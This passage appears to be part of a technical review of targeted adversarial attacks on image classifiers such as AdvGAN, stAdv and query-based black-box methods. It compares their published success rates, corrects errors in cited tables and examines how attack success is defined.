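On ResNet-32, about one attempt in 19 failed. An iterative attack would probably have failed less often, because it can adjust the image after every step, while a generator produces its change in one pass. On Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network, the iterative gradient sign method reached every target, with average changes well within AdvGAN's limit.

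The generator's advantage is speed. AdvGAN altered 1,000 images in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than three hours for an optimisation attack like Carlini and Wagner's. These times exclude training the generator, which is worthwhile only if the attacker has many images to alter. The gap has since narrowed, because DDN needs no training and alters 1,000 MNIST images in under two seconds.

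Xiao's group also tried two simpler losses on MNIST at the same limit of 0.3. With L_adv and the hinge loss but no discriminator, the success rate fell from 98.3% to 91.1%. With L_adv and a plain penalty on the L2 length of the change, similar to the loss in an earlier generator by Baluja and Fischer, it fell to 86.2%. The plain penalty probably did worse than the hinge loss because it pulls even a small change towards zero, whereas the hinge loss ignores any change shorter than c.

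The benefit of the discriminator is more surprising. It further constrains the generator, so one would expect it to make the images look better but the attack succeed somewhat less often. Perhaps it makes training more stable, or the researchers tuned the full loss more carefully than the simpler ones. The comparison covers only MNIST, so it doesn't show that a discriminator helps on ResNet-32.

### One generator for all targets

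AdvGAN's loss contains a fixed target class, so covering all ten classes takes ten generators. *Once a MAN* (Han, Dong and colleagues, 2019) uses a single generator that takes the target label as a second input. It trains without a discriminator, on the cross-entropy for the target class plus the L2 distance from the original image. On CIFAR-10 it trained for 80,000 steps, while ten single-target generators take 200,000, at 20,000 each.

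Two versions of this generator reached the requested label on ResNet-32 in 99.30% and 98.94% of attempts. These rates are higher than AdvGAN's 94.7%, but the changes to the images were also larger. Han's group scaled every change to an L2 length of 10√3072 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 2.17 on the 0-to-1 scale. AdvGAN could change each value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, which limits the L2 length to about 1.74 on the 0-to-1 scale.

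The test also requested all ten labels for each image, including the correct one, but this has little effect on the result. Even if every request for the correct label succeeded, the success rates for the nine wrong labels would still be 99.2% and 98.8%.

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *AI-GAN*, combined a target label as input with a GAN, under the same L-infinity limits as AdvGAN. Each training step works as follows:

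1. The program draws an image x and a random target class t, and the generator produces a change G(x, t).
2. A separate attacker, PGD, makes its own adversarial examples.
3. The discriminator learns two tasks: to tell altered images from unaltered ones, and to assign the correct class to the altered images from both the generator and PGD.
4. The generator learns to make both the classifier and the discriminator answer t, while keeping its images hard to tell from unaltered ones.

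PGD's examples make the discriminator's class output harder to fool, so the generator has to find stronger changes. Bai's group also pre-trained the part of the generator that processes the image. Unlike the AdvGAN paper, *AI-GAN* includes no test with one of these parts removed, so we can't tell from its results which of them matter.

| Network | Average success rate | Lowest target class | Highest target class |
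| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, A | 99.14% | 97.04% (class 2) | 99.96% (class 4) |
| MNIST, B (Carlini and Wagner's design) | 98.50% | 96.26% (class 4) | 99.45% (class 1) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 95.39% | 94.34% (class 5) | 95.90% (classes 1 and 6) |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.84% | 88.91% (class 2) | 98.91% (class 9) |

The two CIFAR-10 averages differ by less than half a point, but the target class hardly matters on ResNet-32 and matters much more on the wide network. On the wide network, 11.1% of attempts fail for class 2 and 1.1% for class 9, so a paper that tested only one target could report a rate ten points higher or lower depending on which it chose. Which classes are hard also depends on the network. Class 4 was the easiest target on one MNIST network and the hardest on the other.

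### The reversed columns in AI-GAN's comparison

*AI-GAN* compares its averages with AdvGAN's success rates in a table that lists AdvGAN at 99.30% on ResNet-32 and 94.70% on the wide network. AdvGAN's own table and the published conference version by Xiao and colleagues both have these figures the other way round. Correcting the swap reverses the ranking of the two methods on both networks.

| Network | AI-GAN | AdvGAN, as printed in *AI-GAN* | AdvGAN, original | Leader as printed | Leader after correction |
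| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-32 | 95.39% | 99.30% | 94.7% | AdvGAN, by 3.9 points | AI-GAN, by 0.7 points |
| Wide ResNet | 95.84% | 94.70% | 99.3% | AI-GAN, by 1.1 points | AdvGAN, by 3.5 points |

*AI-GAN* is much more likely to have copied the two rates in the wrong order than to have corrected a mistake in the original. Although Bo Li is an author of both papers, nothing in either supports a correction. *AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019) had already copied the rates in the original order.

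A longer paper, *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), repeats the reversed columns and also reverses AdvGAN's black-box rates. It lists 81.80% for ResNet-32 and 78.50% for the wide network, where the original has 78.5% and 81.8%. As printed, AI-GAN's black-box rates of 79.65% and 75.94% are lower than AdvGAN's on both networks. With AdvGAN's rates corrected, AI-GAN leads AdvGAN by about one percentage point on ResNet-32 and trails it by about six on the wide network.

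*AI-GAN*'s claim to do better "in most cases" still holds, since it wins on three of the four undefended networks either way. But its corrected lead on ResNet-32 is small. AdvGAN's 94.7% falls within AI-GAN's range of 94.34% to 95.90% across target classes, and the two papers probably attacked separately trained copies of the network. On the wide network, AdvGAN's 99.3% is higher than AI-GAN's rate for any target class. The two attacks seem about equally successful on ResNet-32, and AI-GAN's real advantage seems to be that it needs one generator instead of ten.

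### Later generators

*AdvGAN++* reports success rates of 97.2% on ResNet-32 and 99.92% on the wide network and presents both as improvements on AdvGAN. However, Mangla and colleagues count any label other than the true one as a success, and their loss lowers the probability of the true class without specifying a target class. At least some of the improvement may therefore come from an easier task. Their generator takes the classifier's internal features for each image as input, so the attacker still needs access to the classifier after the generator is trained.

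Their MNIST comparison contains another copying error. It gives AdvGAN's rate on "Lenet C" as 97.9%, which is the original figure for network A. The correct figure for C is 98.3%, which reduces the improvement over AdvGAN from 0.5 points to 0.1. The name "Lenet" is also misleading, because AdvGAN's C is Carlini and Wagner's design.

*Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space* (Shukla and Banerjee, 2023) uses the classifier under attack as the discriminator. The method sets no fixed limit on the change, and the paper reports targeted success rates of 92.86% on MNIST and 85.74% on CIFAR-10, although the ten MNIST rates in its table average 93.8%. The discriminator's training loss falls when it assigns generated images to the target class, so the classifier is trained to make the errors the attack is meant to cause. Its average clean accuracy also drops, to 88.8% on MNIST and 71.7%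 on CIFAR-10. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the attack would fool a classifier trained independently.

*NODE-AdvGAN* (2024) attacks a separate classifier, a DenseNet121 trained on CIFAR-10. Its two versions reached the target in 96.86% and 96.37% of attempts, compared with 85.48% for the original AdvGAN. AdvGAN's rate here is nine percentage points lower than the 2018 AdvGAN paper reports on ResNet-32, so the published rate is a poor substitute for running AdvGAN on the network being tested.

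Recent work focuses more on fooling networks that the attacker can't inspect. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) observes that a targeted change works much like adding features of the target class to the image. It argues that such changes fool unfamiliar networks more often if they contain more of these features and render them more completely. Its method masks random parts of the change during training so that the remaining parts still carry complete features of the target.

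The 2025 generator by Huan and colleagues, which is untargeted, lowered LeNet-5's accuracy on MNIST from 99.1% to 18.7%, while random noise of a similar size left it at 99.2%. On CIFAR-10, the generator lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 28.2%, but noise alone lowered it to 82.3%.

### Moving pixels instead of changing their values

A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same to a person, but many of its pixel values change, and the L2 distance from the original can be large. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) exploits this with an attack called stAdv. The attack has full access to the classifier and searches for a separate deformation for each image instead of training a generator.

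The deformation is a flow field that gives each pixel of the altered image a horizontal displacement Δu and a vertical displacement Δv. A pixel at position (u, v) takes its value from position (u + Δu, v + Δv) in the original. That position usually falls between pixels, so the attack averages the four surrounding pixel values, giving nearer ones more weight.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2 and its right-hand neighbour 0.8. With a flow of (0.25, 0), the new value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. This quarter-pixel shift changes the value by 0.15, almost five times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. In a uniform area, such as the blank background of a digit, the same flow changes nothing. The new value is always an average of existing ones, so it can't leave the valid range.

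The attack minimises L_adv + τ · L_flow, where L_adv is again the margin loss and τ is 0.05. The smoothness loss L_flow adds up, over all pairs of neighbouring pixels p and q,

√((Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)²)

If two neighbouring pixels have flows of (0.25, 0) and (−0.05, 0.4), the pair adds √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 to the loss. If both have the same flow, the pair adds nothing, however large the flow is. The loss therefore penalises tearing and wrinkling but allows whole regions to move together. The attack does not limit how much a pixel value may change.

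On undefended networks, stAdv nearly always reached its target:

| Network | Clean accuracy | stAdv's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, A | 98.58% | 99.95% |
| MNIST, B | 98.94% | 99.98% |
| MNIST, C | 99.11% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 93.16% | 99.56% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.82% | 98.84% |

The stAdv paper gives its CIFAR-10 networks 0.47 million and 46.16 million weights, which confirms that they are the narrow ResNet-32 and the w32-10 design. Its MNIST network C has two convolutional layers and comes from Tramèr and colleagues. This is a different network from AdvGAN's C, although the two papers share most of their authors and both networks have an accuracy of about 99.1%.

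stAdv's 99.56% on ResNet-32 is almost five points above AdvGAN's 94.7%, but this doesn't make deformation the stronger kind of attack. stAdv optimises each image separately and has no pixel limit, while AdvGAN gets one pass and a limit of 8/255.

#### Against defended networks

Xiao's group also tested stAdv on networks adversarially trained in three ways. "Single-step" networks were trained on examples from the fast gradient sign method, "ensemble" networks were also trained on such examples made against other networks, and "PGD" networks were trained on examples from PGD. The table also includes AdvGAN's results, taken from the AdvGAN paper. Both papers report the same CIFAR-10 rates for the other two attacks, so they very probably used the same defended networks.

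| Network and training | Fast gradient sign | Carlini and Wagner's | AdvGAN | stAdv |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-32, single-step | 13.10% | 11.9% | 16.03% | 43.36% |
| ResNet-32, ensemble | 10.00% | 10.3% | 14.32% | 36.89% |
| ResNet-32, PGD | 22.8% | 21.4% | 29.47% | 49.19% |
| Wide ResNet, single-step | 5.04% | 7.61% | 14.26% | 31.66% |
| Wide ResNet, ensemble | 4.65% | 8.43% | 13.94% | 29.56% |
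| Wide ResNet, PGD | 14.9% | 13.90% | 20.75% | 31.6% |

On ResNet-32, stAdv succeeded at least 1.7 times as often as AdvGAN and more than twice as often as the other two attacks. On defended MNIST networks, stAdv's success rates ranged from 28.13% to 50.17%. The paper's text puts them above 30% for every defence, but three of the fifteen rates are slightly below that. AI-GAN's rates on defended CIFAR-10 networks were all around 10%.

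These defences trained on changes within an L-infinity limit, which stAdv's deformations can exceed. The results are good evidence that such training protects much less against a different kind of change, but weaker evidence that stAdv is the better attack, because the other attacks had to stay within limits that didn't apply to stAdv.

All the rates in the table also understate what an informed attacker could do. The researchers made the altered images against the undefended network and then tested them on the defended one, so no attack could adapt to the defence. If any wrong label counted as a success, the rates may also include ordinary mistakes. Neither paper gives the defended networks' accuracy on unaltered images, which would show how common those mistakes are.

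Xiao and colleagues did test an attacker who knew about a simpler defence, which replaces each pixel with the average of the 3×3 square around it before classification. The defence initially restored accuracy on stAdv's images to 45.12% for ResNet-32 and 50.12% for the wide network, compared with roughly 70% for fast gradient sign images and 80% for Carlini and Wagner's. When they treated the averaging step as part of the network and ran stAdv again, its success rate returned to nearly 100%.

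## Attacks that see only the network's outputs

An attacker who doesn't have a network's weights can attack a substitute network instead, as AdvGAN's black-box version does. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images to make a wide ResNet assign them a chosen class. A ResNet-32 that the attack had never queried assigned 80.3% of them the same class. But the attacker needs suitable training data for the substitute. Without a substitute, the attacker can query the original network by sending it an image and using the output to choose the next one.

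With enough queries, an attacker who sees class scores can estimate the gradient very accurately and then run a white-box attack. A success rate without a cap on queries is therefore a poor measure of how hard the black-box problem is. Queries also take time, and some services charge for them. Many papers set a query budget, the largest number of queries allowed per image, and count an attempt as a failure if it doesn't reach the target class within that budget.

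### Estimating the gradient by finite differences

The finite-difference method measures the slope of a loss g separately for each pixel value. The attacker queries the network once with value i raised by a small amount δ and once with it lowered by δ, then calculates

slopeᵢ ≈ (g(x + δeᵢ) − g(x − δeᵢ)) / 2δ

where eᵢ is 1 for value i and 0 for all the others.

In the four-pixel example used earlier for gradient attacks, class 1 led the target, class 2, by 0.6 in logits. An attacker who sees only the probabilities, 0.557 and 0.306, can compute this lead as log(0.557/0.306). Raising pixel 1 by 0.01 increases the lead to 0.62, and lowering it by 0.01 reduces the lead to 0.58. The slope is 0.04/0.02 = 2, which equals the difference between the two classes' weights for that pixel. Measuring all four slopes takes eight queries, two per pixel.

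One full gradient takes 1,568 queries for an MNIST image and 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. For a 299-by-299-pixel ImageNet photograph, it takes 536,406, according to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018).

### The attack on ResNet-32 with 61,440 queries

The survey by Bhambri and colleagues lists a targeted attack on ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10 with 61,440 queries and a 100% success rate. The result comes from the paper by Bhagoji and colleagues, who posted an earlier version in December 2017 as *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. The survey identifies the network correctly in this entry, but not in its 48% entry. The network is a standard 32-layer ResNet with 92.4% accuracy.

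The attack is the iterative gradient sign method with estimated gradients. Its loss is the lead of the strongest rival over the target class, in logits. At each step it estimates the gradient, moves every value by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale and keeps the total change to each value within 8. It takes ten steps, so the cost is

2 queries × 3,072 values × 10 steps = 61,440 queries.

Bhagoji's group ran the attack on 1,000 random test images, with a random wrong class as the target for each. Its success rate was 100%, and the average L2 distance was 89.5 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 0.35 on the 0-to-1 scale. The white-box version had the same success rate and average distance but was faster than the black-box version, which took about 30 seconds per image.

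Running all ten steps always takes 61,440 queries, though the survey reports this number as an average. An attacker who checked the label after each step could often stop sooner. On Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network, the iterative method needed an average change of 0.014 for a random target, or about four steps of this size.

On MNIST the attack takes 40 steps and 2 × 784 × 40 = 62,720 queries. The survey seems to have swapped the targeted and untargeted results. It gives a success rate of 100% for the targeted attack, and 99.7% with an average distance of 2.7 for the untargeted one. In the original paper, 99.7% and 2.7 are the targeted results for this loss.

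#### Fewer queries per gradient

Bhagoji and colleagues also tried two estimates that need fewer queries. One divides the pixel values into random groups of eight and shifts each group together, so two queries give the group's average slope. The other measures slopes only along principal components, the main patterns in which images vary, and the attacker must first calculate these from similar images. This method uses 400 components on CIFAR-10 and 100 on MNIST.

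| Slopes measured for | Queries | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | Network A, MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every value | About 62,000 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Random groups of eight | About 8,000 | 97.0% | 73.8% |
| Principal components | About 8,000 | 81.0% | 96.2% |

The better shortcut depends on the dataset, perhaps because a hundred patterns describe handwritten digits much better than a few hundred describe photographs.

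Another approach shifts all the pixel values at once in a random direction, measures the slope along it and averages the results over many directions. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) found that the choice of random distribution makes little difference. The attacker can choose the number of directions regardless of image size, but too few give a poor estimate. Bhagoji and colleagues' untargeted attack on ResNet-32 with 7,680 queries succeeded 88.0% of the time with random directions and 99.0% with random groups. *Prior Convictions* (2018) saves queries by reusing information, since the gradient changes little from one step to the next and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes.

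ZOO, an older attack by Chen and colleagues, updates a few values at a time without computing a full gradient. It reached every target on MNIST with a smaller average distance than Bhagoji's attack, 2.1 against 2.7, but used far more queries. Bhagoji's group reported about 1.5 million queries for ZOO in the paper and 770,000 in its supplement. The lower figure fits the settings in the survey, since 3,000 steps with 128 values each, at two queries per value, make 768,000 queries.

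#### Defended networks

The finite-difference attack also works on some defended networks. Its targeted version succeeded 99.5% of the time on a ResNet-32 adversarially trained with single-step examples, and 95.7% of the time on one trained with ensemble adversarial training. AdvGAN did far worse against the same two kinds of defence, but its images were made for an undefended network, whereas the finite-difference attack queries the defended network and can adapt to it. Adversarial training with iterative examples limited the finite-difference attack's success rate to 18.3%, but also lowered clean accuracy to 79.1%.

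A simpler defence is to round the probabilities to two decimal places. A small change to one pixel then often leaves the output exactly the same, so the estimated slope is zero. With rounding, no version of the attack succeeded more than 28% of the time on undefended networks. The drawback is that legitimate users also get less precise probabilities.

### Random and evolutionary search

An attacker who sees class scores can also try changes and keep those that help the target class, without estimating a gradient. Square Attack, for example, changes random squares of the image by the largest allowed amount, up or down. Moon's attack starts with every value lowered by the full limit and switches groups of values to the opposite extreme whenever this reduces the loss.

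GenAttack, which Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, introduced, works like natural selection. It keeps a population of altered images and gives each a fitness of

log F(x)ₜ − log Σⱼ≠ₜ F(x)ⱼ

which rises with the target's probability and is zero when that probability is 0.5. Fitter images are more likely to become parents. Each child takes some of its pixel values from one parent and the rest from the other, and the attack then adds random changes. Bhambri and colleagues give the first parent's share as its fitness divided by the sum of both parents' fitness. That rule can't work as intended while the target's probability is below 0.5, because fitness is then negative. Of two parents with fitness −1 and −3, the fitter one would supply only a quarter of the values.

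According to the survey, GenAttack succeeded on 96.5% of targeted CIFAR-10 attempts, with an average of 804 queries and a cap of 100,000. That average is less than 1/75 of 61,440. But it can't include the failed attempts at 100,000 queries each, because those 3.5% of attempts would alone have added 3,500 to it. The survey doesn't list the network or the perturbation limit for this result.

Attacks can be compared more fairly when they have the same query limit. Ughi and colleagues allowed five targeted attacks at most 3,000 queries per image on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, and 15,000 on ImageNet. Square Attack had the highest success rate on undefended networks, and Moon's attack had the highest on adversarially trained ones. Both try only the largest allowed changes to the image. When the allowed change was especially small, the researchers' own method did better. It fits a simple curved surface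 to the losses seen so far and moves towards the lowest point of that surface.

#### How GRAPE counts queries

Suwandi and Yin's attack, GRAPE, from August 2026, also fits a model to past losses. The model estimates the slope of the loss in every direction and the uncertainty of each estimate. GRAPE uses five queries to improve these estimates, then takes up to 30 steps in the directions with the largest expected reduction in loss. An older method chooses the direction most likely to reduce the loss, even though the reduction may be tiny. In one of Suwandi and Yin's examples, two directions each have a 97.7% chance of reducing the loss, but the expected reduction is ten times larger in one than in the other. On MNIST, GRAPE needed an average of 216 queries, compared with 827 for the older method.

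GRAPE is an untargeted attack that uses the network's logits. It succeeds as soon as a queried image gives any wrong class a higher logit than the true class. A targeted version would have to continue until the target class had the highest logit. Each image sent through the network counts as one query, and a failed attempt counts as the full budget of 2,000 queries on MNIST or 4,000 on CIFAR-10.

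If two attempts succeed after 100 and 300 queries and a third fails, the average under this rule is 800 with a budget of 2,000 and about 1,467 with a budget of 4,000. Leaving out the failure gives an average of 200. Counting each failure as the full budget keeps an attack that gives up on hard images from looking efficient, but it makes the average depend on the budget. Random search averaged 3,222 queries on CIFAR-10, close to the cap of 4,000, so many of its attempts probably failed. If so, GRAPE's advantage over it is larger than the gap between the two averages.

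### When only the label is visible

*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) notes that label-only attacks are much harder to design than attacks that see class scores. The label changes only at the decision boundary, so finite differences are all zero near the original image. Label-only attacks therefore search at the boundary.

A targeted attack usually starts from a real image of the target class and moves it towards the original image while the network still assigns it the target label. An untargeted attack can start from random noise because any wrong label will do, but the network may never assign the target label to noise.

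The first altered images look very different from the original. Suppose a photograph of a ship and one of a cat are an L2 distance of 15 apart, and the network labels a blend of the two "cat" once it is at least 60% cat. The attack can find this point in ten queries by repeatedly halving the range of possible blends, but the resulting image is still a distance of 9 from the ship. To get within 0.5, the attack has to shrink the change 18-fold while keeping the label "cat".

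Score-based attacks usually start with a small change to the original image that does not yet produce the target label. This attack starts with an image that the network already assigns the target label but that differs greatly from the original, so its success rate is 100% from the first query unless the test also limits the distance between the two images.

The attacks differ in how they reduce the distance. Boundary Attack takes random steps along the boundary and keeps those that bring it closer to the original. Opt-Attack searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest to the original, but measuring the distance in each direction takes several queries. Sign-OPT compares two directions with only one query. It goes the same distance in a slightly different direction and checks the label. If the network still outputs the target class, the boundary is closer in the new direction.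 Sign-OPT combines many of these comparisons to decide where to move.

#### A comparison at 8,000 queries

In *L_p-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared targeted label-only attacks on Carlini and Wagner's network designs. They counted an attempt as successful if it reached the target class within 8,000 queries and an L2 distance of 1.5 on MNIST or 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

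| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST median L2 | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 median L2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary Attack | 4.72% | 1.97 | 1.96% | 2.12 |
| Opt-Attack | 4.62% | 2.59 | 15.44% | 1.24 |
| Sign-OPT | 37.38% | 1.75 | 73.03% | 0.36 |
| Zhou and colleagues' attack | 38.38% | 1.66 | 76.54% | 0.28 |

Zhou's attack first runs Sign-OPT, then uses its remaining queries to find parts of the change that it can undo without losing the target label. This left 29% of pixels unchanged on MNIST and 9% on CIFAR-10. The attack's lead over Sign-OPT in success rate is too small to mean much with about 100 images per attack. (The paper says 100, but a result of 37.38% isn't possible with exactly 100 images.) The gap between these two attacks and the older ones is far too large to be chance.

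The low success rates on MNIST are partly due to the strict distance limit. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack needed an average distance of 1.76 for a random target on the same type of network, so even a very good attack would exceed a limit of 1.5 on many images. On CIFAR-10, their attack needed an average of only 0.33, well within the limit of 0.5.

Targeted attacks were also harder than untargeted ones. With the same query budget and limits, Sign-OPT's untargeted success rate was 84% on MNIST and 90% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the untargeted rate rose from 46% with 4,000 queries to 94% with 14,000.

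With an L-infinity limit of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues' targeted attack succeeded 23.68% of the time with 8,000 queries. Bhagoji's attack with random groups reached 97.0% on ResNet-32 with almost the same limit and 7,680 queries. The networks differ, but Carlini and Wagner's design is not especially hard to attack, since their own L-infinity attack needed an average change of only 0.013. Most of the gap probably comes from Bhagoji's use of the class scores.

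#### Using the queries to train a generator

The untargeted generator that Huan and colleagues trained against a LeNet-5 also learns from labels alone. It uses flow matching, in which a network learns to turn random noise into realistic data through a series of small steps. A second stage of training adds randomness to the later steps and uses the classifier's label to check whether each finished image meets the attack's goal. Because this yes-or-no result has no useful gradient, training uses the gradient of the probability of success instead, which makes the random steps that led to successful images more likely.

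The attacker uses the queries to train the generator rather than to alter a single image, so their number can't be compared directly with GRAPE's 216 or Bhagoji's 61,440. The number of queries per image depends on how many images the attacker goes on to produce. The attacker could in principle make the method targeted by asking whether the label is the chosen class, but fewer of the early answers would be yes, so training would probably take more queries.

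## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

The basic test of a targeted attack is whether the network labels the altered image as the target class. Researchers may add other conditions:

- the network gives the target class at least a set probability
- the change stays within a stated limit
- the image still works after rounding to whole pixel values
- the network classified the original image correctly
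- the network did not already assign the original image to the target class

The conditions on the original image decide which attempts count, and the others decide which of those attempts succeeded.

Published definitions of success are usually one sentence long and sound alike, but the experiments behind them differ. Carlini and Wagner count a success if the altered image gets the target label, "no matter how much change was required". *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) defines the success rate as "the proportion of adversarial examples being misclassified as the targeted class". *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) defines it as "the probability of perturbing a natural image to a specific target class". *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and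 colleagues, 2018) gives the formula used to score a contest.

| Source | Minimum probability | Limit on the change | Images attacked | True class allowed as target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and Wagner | None | None | First 1,000 test images | No |
| Xu and colleagues | None | None | First 1,000 test images | No |
| Su and colleagues | None | One pixel | Correctly classified CIFAR-10 images | No |
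| Labib and colleagues | 95% | None | 50,000 ImageNet images, among others | No |
| Han and colleagues | None | L2 length of 2.17 | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | Yes |
| Kurakin and colleagues | None | L-infinity of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255 | 5,000 new photographs | No |

### Wrong labels other than the target

Google Brain ran the contest for the 2017 NIPS conference on machine learning. Teams submitted programs for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. The organisers ran every attack on the same 5,000 photographs, then ran the defences on the altered images. A targeted attack a received the score

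(1 / (|D| · N)) · Σ_d Σₖ [d(a(Iₖ, tₖ)) = tₖ]

Here N is the number of images, |D| is the number of defences, and tₖ is the target class for image Iₖ. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose the photograph shows a goose and the target is "school bus". If a defence outputs "albatross", neither the attack nor the defence gets a point, because the attack scores only for "school bus" and the defence only for "goose". Subtracting a network's accuracy from 100% therefore doesn't give the targeted success rate.

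A targeted attack succeeds only if the network outputs the target class, because the attacker claims to control the answer. Heavy random noise also causes wrong labels, so an attack shouldn't get credit for a wrong label other than its target. If any wrong label counted, the choice of target would have no effect on the score. Su and colleagues also count a targeted attack as a failure when the network outputs a different wrong class.

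A team from Tsinghua University won both attack tracks, scoring 0.782 for its untargeted attack and 0.402 for its targeted one. Judging by the printed totals, both scores cover 525,000 attempts, or 5,000 images against each of 105 defences. Every targeted attack scored zero against at least one defence, while the most consistent untargeted attack fooled each defence on at least 34% of the images. This gap is partly due to the scoring rule, but teams also couldn't query the defences, and the winners saw no sign that their targeted images fooled any networks except those used to make them.

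Xu and colleagues report both accuracy and targeted success, so readers can work out how many images received a wrong label other than the target. Their defence replaces each pixel with the median of a 2×2 window before the image reaches the network. They aimed Carlini and Wagner's attacks at the class that follows the true one in order, and did not adapt the attacks to the smoothing.

| Dataset and attack | Labelled as target | Labelled correctly | Labelled as another wrong class |
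| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, L2 | 2.2% | 87.9% | 9.9% |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 1.1% | 93.6% | 5.3% |
| MNIST, L0 | 5.7% | 75.8% | 18.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 3.3% | 67.2% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 3.7% | 67.0% | 29.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 2.8% | 70.2% | 27.0% |

On CIFAR-10, counting every wrong label as a success would make the attacks look about ten times as effective as they were. Even the success rate of around 3% may come entirely from the network's ordinary errors. With smoothing, the network misclassified 27% of the unaltered images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, 3% of the images would be classified as the target class without any attack. On MNIST, the same calculation gives less than 0.1%, so the attacks caused most of the successes there.

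Xiao and colleagues write in the AdvGAN paper that their attack came first in a public MNIST challenge "with 92.76% accuracy". This is the defended network's accuracy under attack, not the attack's success rate, so a lower figure is better for the attacker. The network mislabeled only 7.24% of the images, counting any wrong label.

### Confidence thresholds

The predicted class can be only slightly more probable than the next one. In an example from Labib and colleagues, the untargeted DeepFool attack changed the classification of a goose photograph to "albatross", with a probability of 48.57% against 48.51% for "goose". Their own targeted attack normally requires a probability of at least 95%, and stops after 100 steps if it hasn't reached that. They also tried lower minimums on ImageNet.

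| Minimum probability | Success rate | Size of the change | Mean probability of the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 1.44% | 35% |
| 50% | 99% | 1.55% | 66% |
| 70% | 99% | 1.73% | 81% |
| 90% | 98% | 2.03% | 94% |

A 90% threshold made the changes about 40% larger but lowered the success rate by only one percentage point. On satellite images, the changes grew by 50% and the success rate stayed at 98%. These attacks had no limit on how much they could change an image, so they could almost always meet a stricter test by changing it more. An attack that is already at its limit can't do that, so a threshold would turn some of its narrow successes into failures.

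In one of their tests, Su and colleagues stopped the search early once the target's probability passed 50%, but this was not a threshold for success, and an attempt that never reached 50% could still count as successful. In their test on the standard CIFAR-10 images, the target's probability averaged 49.34% over the successful attacks on one network, VGG16, so at most about half of those successes could have passed a 95% threshold.

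The same threshold can also be strict for one network and almost meaningless for another. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten logits summed to an average of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one trained with defensive distillation, about 83 times as much. If the target's logit is 0.06 higher than that of its only serious rival, the softmax gives the target a probability of about 51%. Multiplying every logit by 83 raises the lead to about 5 and the probability to over 99%, without changing the predicted label. Nearly any image that the distilled network classifies as the target will therefore pass a 95% threshold.

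### Limits on the change

Without a limit on how much an attack can change an image, very large changes can count as successes. For example, Carlini and Wagner report a 1% worst-case success rate for the single-step gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, with an average L-infinity distance about 11 times the common limit of 8/255. Their rule of setting no limit is still reasonable for comparing minimum-distortion attacks, because they report the distance next to the success rate.

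Researchers also enforce limits on the size of the change in different ways. In the 2017 contest, Kurakin and colleagues drew a limit at random for each batch of 100 images and gave it to the attack as an input. They then clipped any larger change back to the limit before running the defences. An attack that exceeded the limit could still score, but only if it still worked after the clipping.

Han and colleagues instead scaled every change to the same L2 length, which enlarges small changes as well as shrinking big ones. As they increased this length on CIFAR-10, the success rate rose and then dipped slightly at the largest lengths. If the length only had an upper limit, an ideal attack's success rate could not fall as the limit rose, because the attack could still use the smaller changes that worked before. Their rates therefore describe changes of one exact length, and an attack that could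 choose any length up to that limit might do better.

### Rounding to whole pixel values

Image files usually store pixel values as whole numbers, but most attacks compute fractional values. Saving the altered image rounds each value by up to half a level, which can undo the attack.

Rounding is more likely to undo an attack when the changes are small. According to Carlini and Wagner, it rarely matters for the fast gradient sign method at a limit of 0.1, which is 25.5 levels. Their own L2 attack makes much smaller changes. On CIFAR-10, its average distance for a random target is 0.33, or about 1.5 levels per value when spread evenly over all 3,072 values. For the easiest target, it is 0.17, or about 0.8 levels per value. Because the confidence parameter κ is 0, the loss also doesn't reward moving further into the target class, so the altered images end up near the class boundary, where a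 slight disturbance can change the label.

Carlini and Wagner therefore round every image before judging whether the attack succeeded. If rounding breaks the attack, they try to restore it by changing one pixel value at a time, and this never failed. Earlier researchers had mostly ignored the problem. Kurakin and colleagues warn that rounding to 8 bits per value sometimes defeats L-BFGS, the first minimum-distortion attack.

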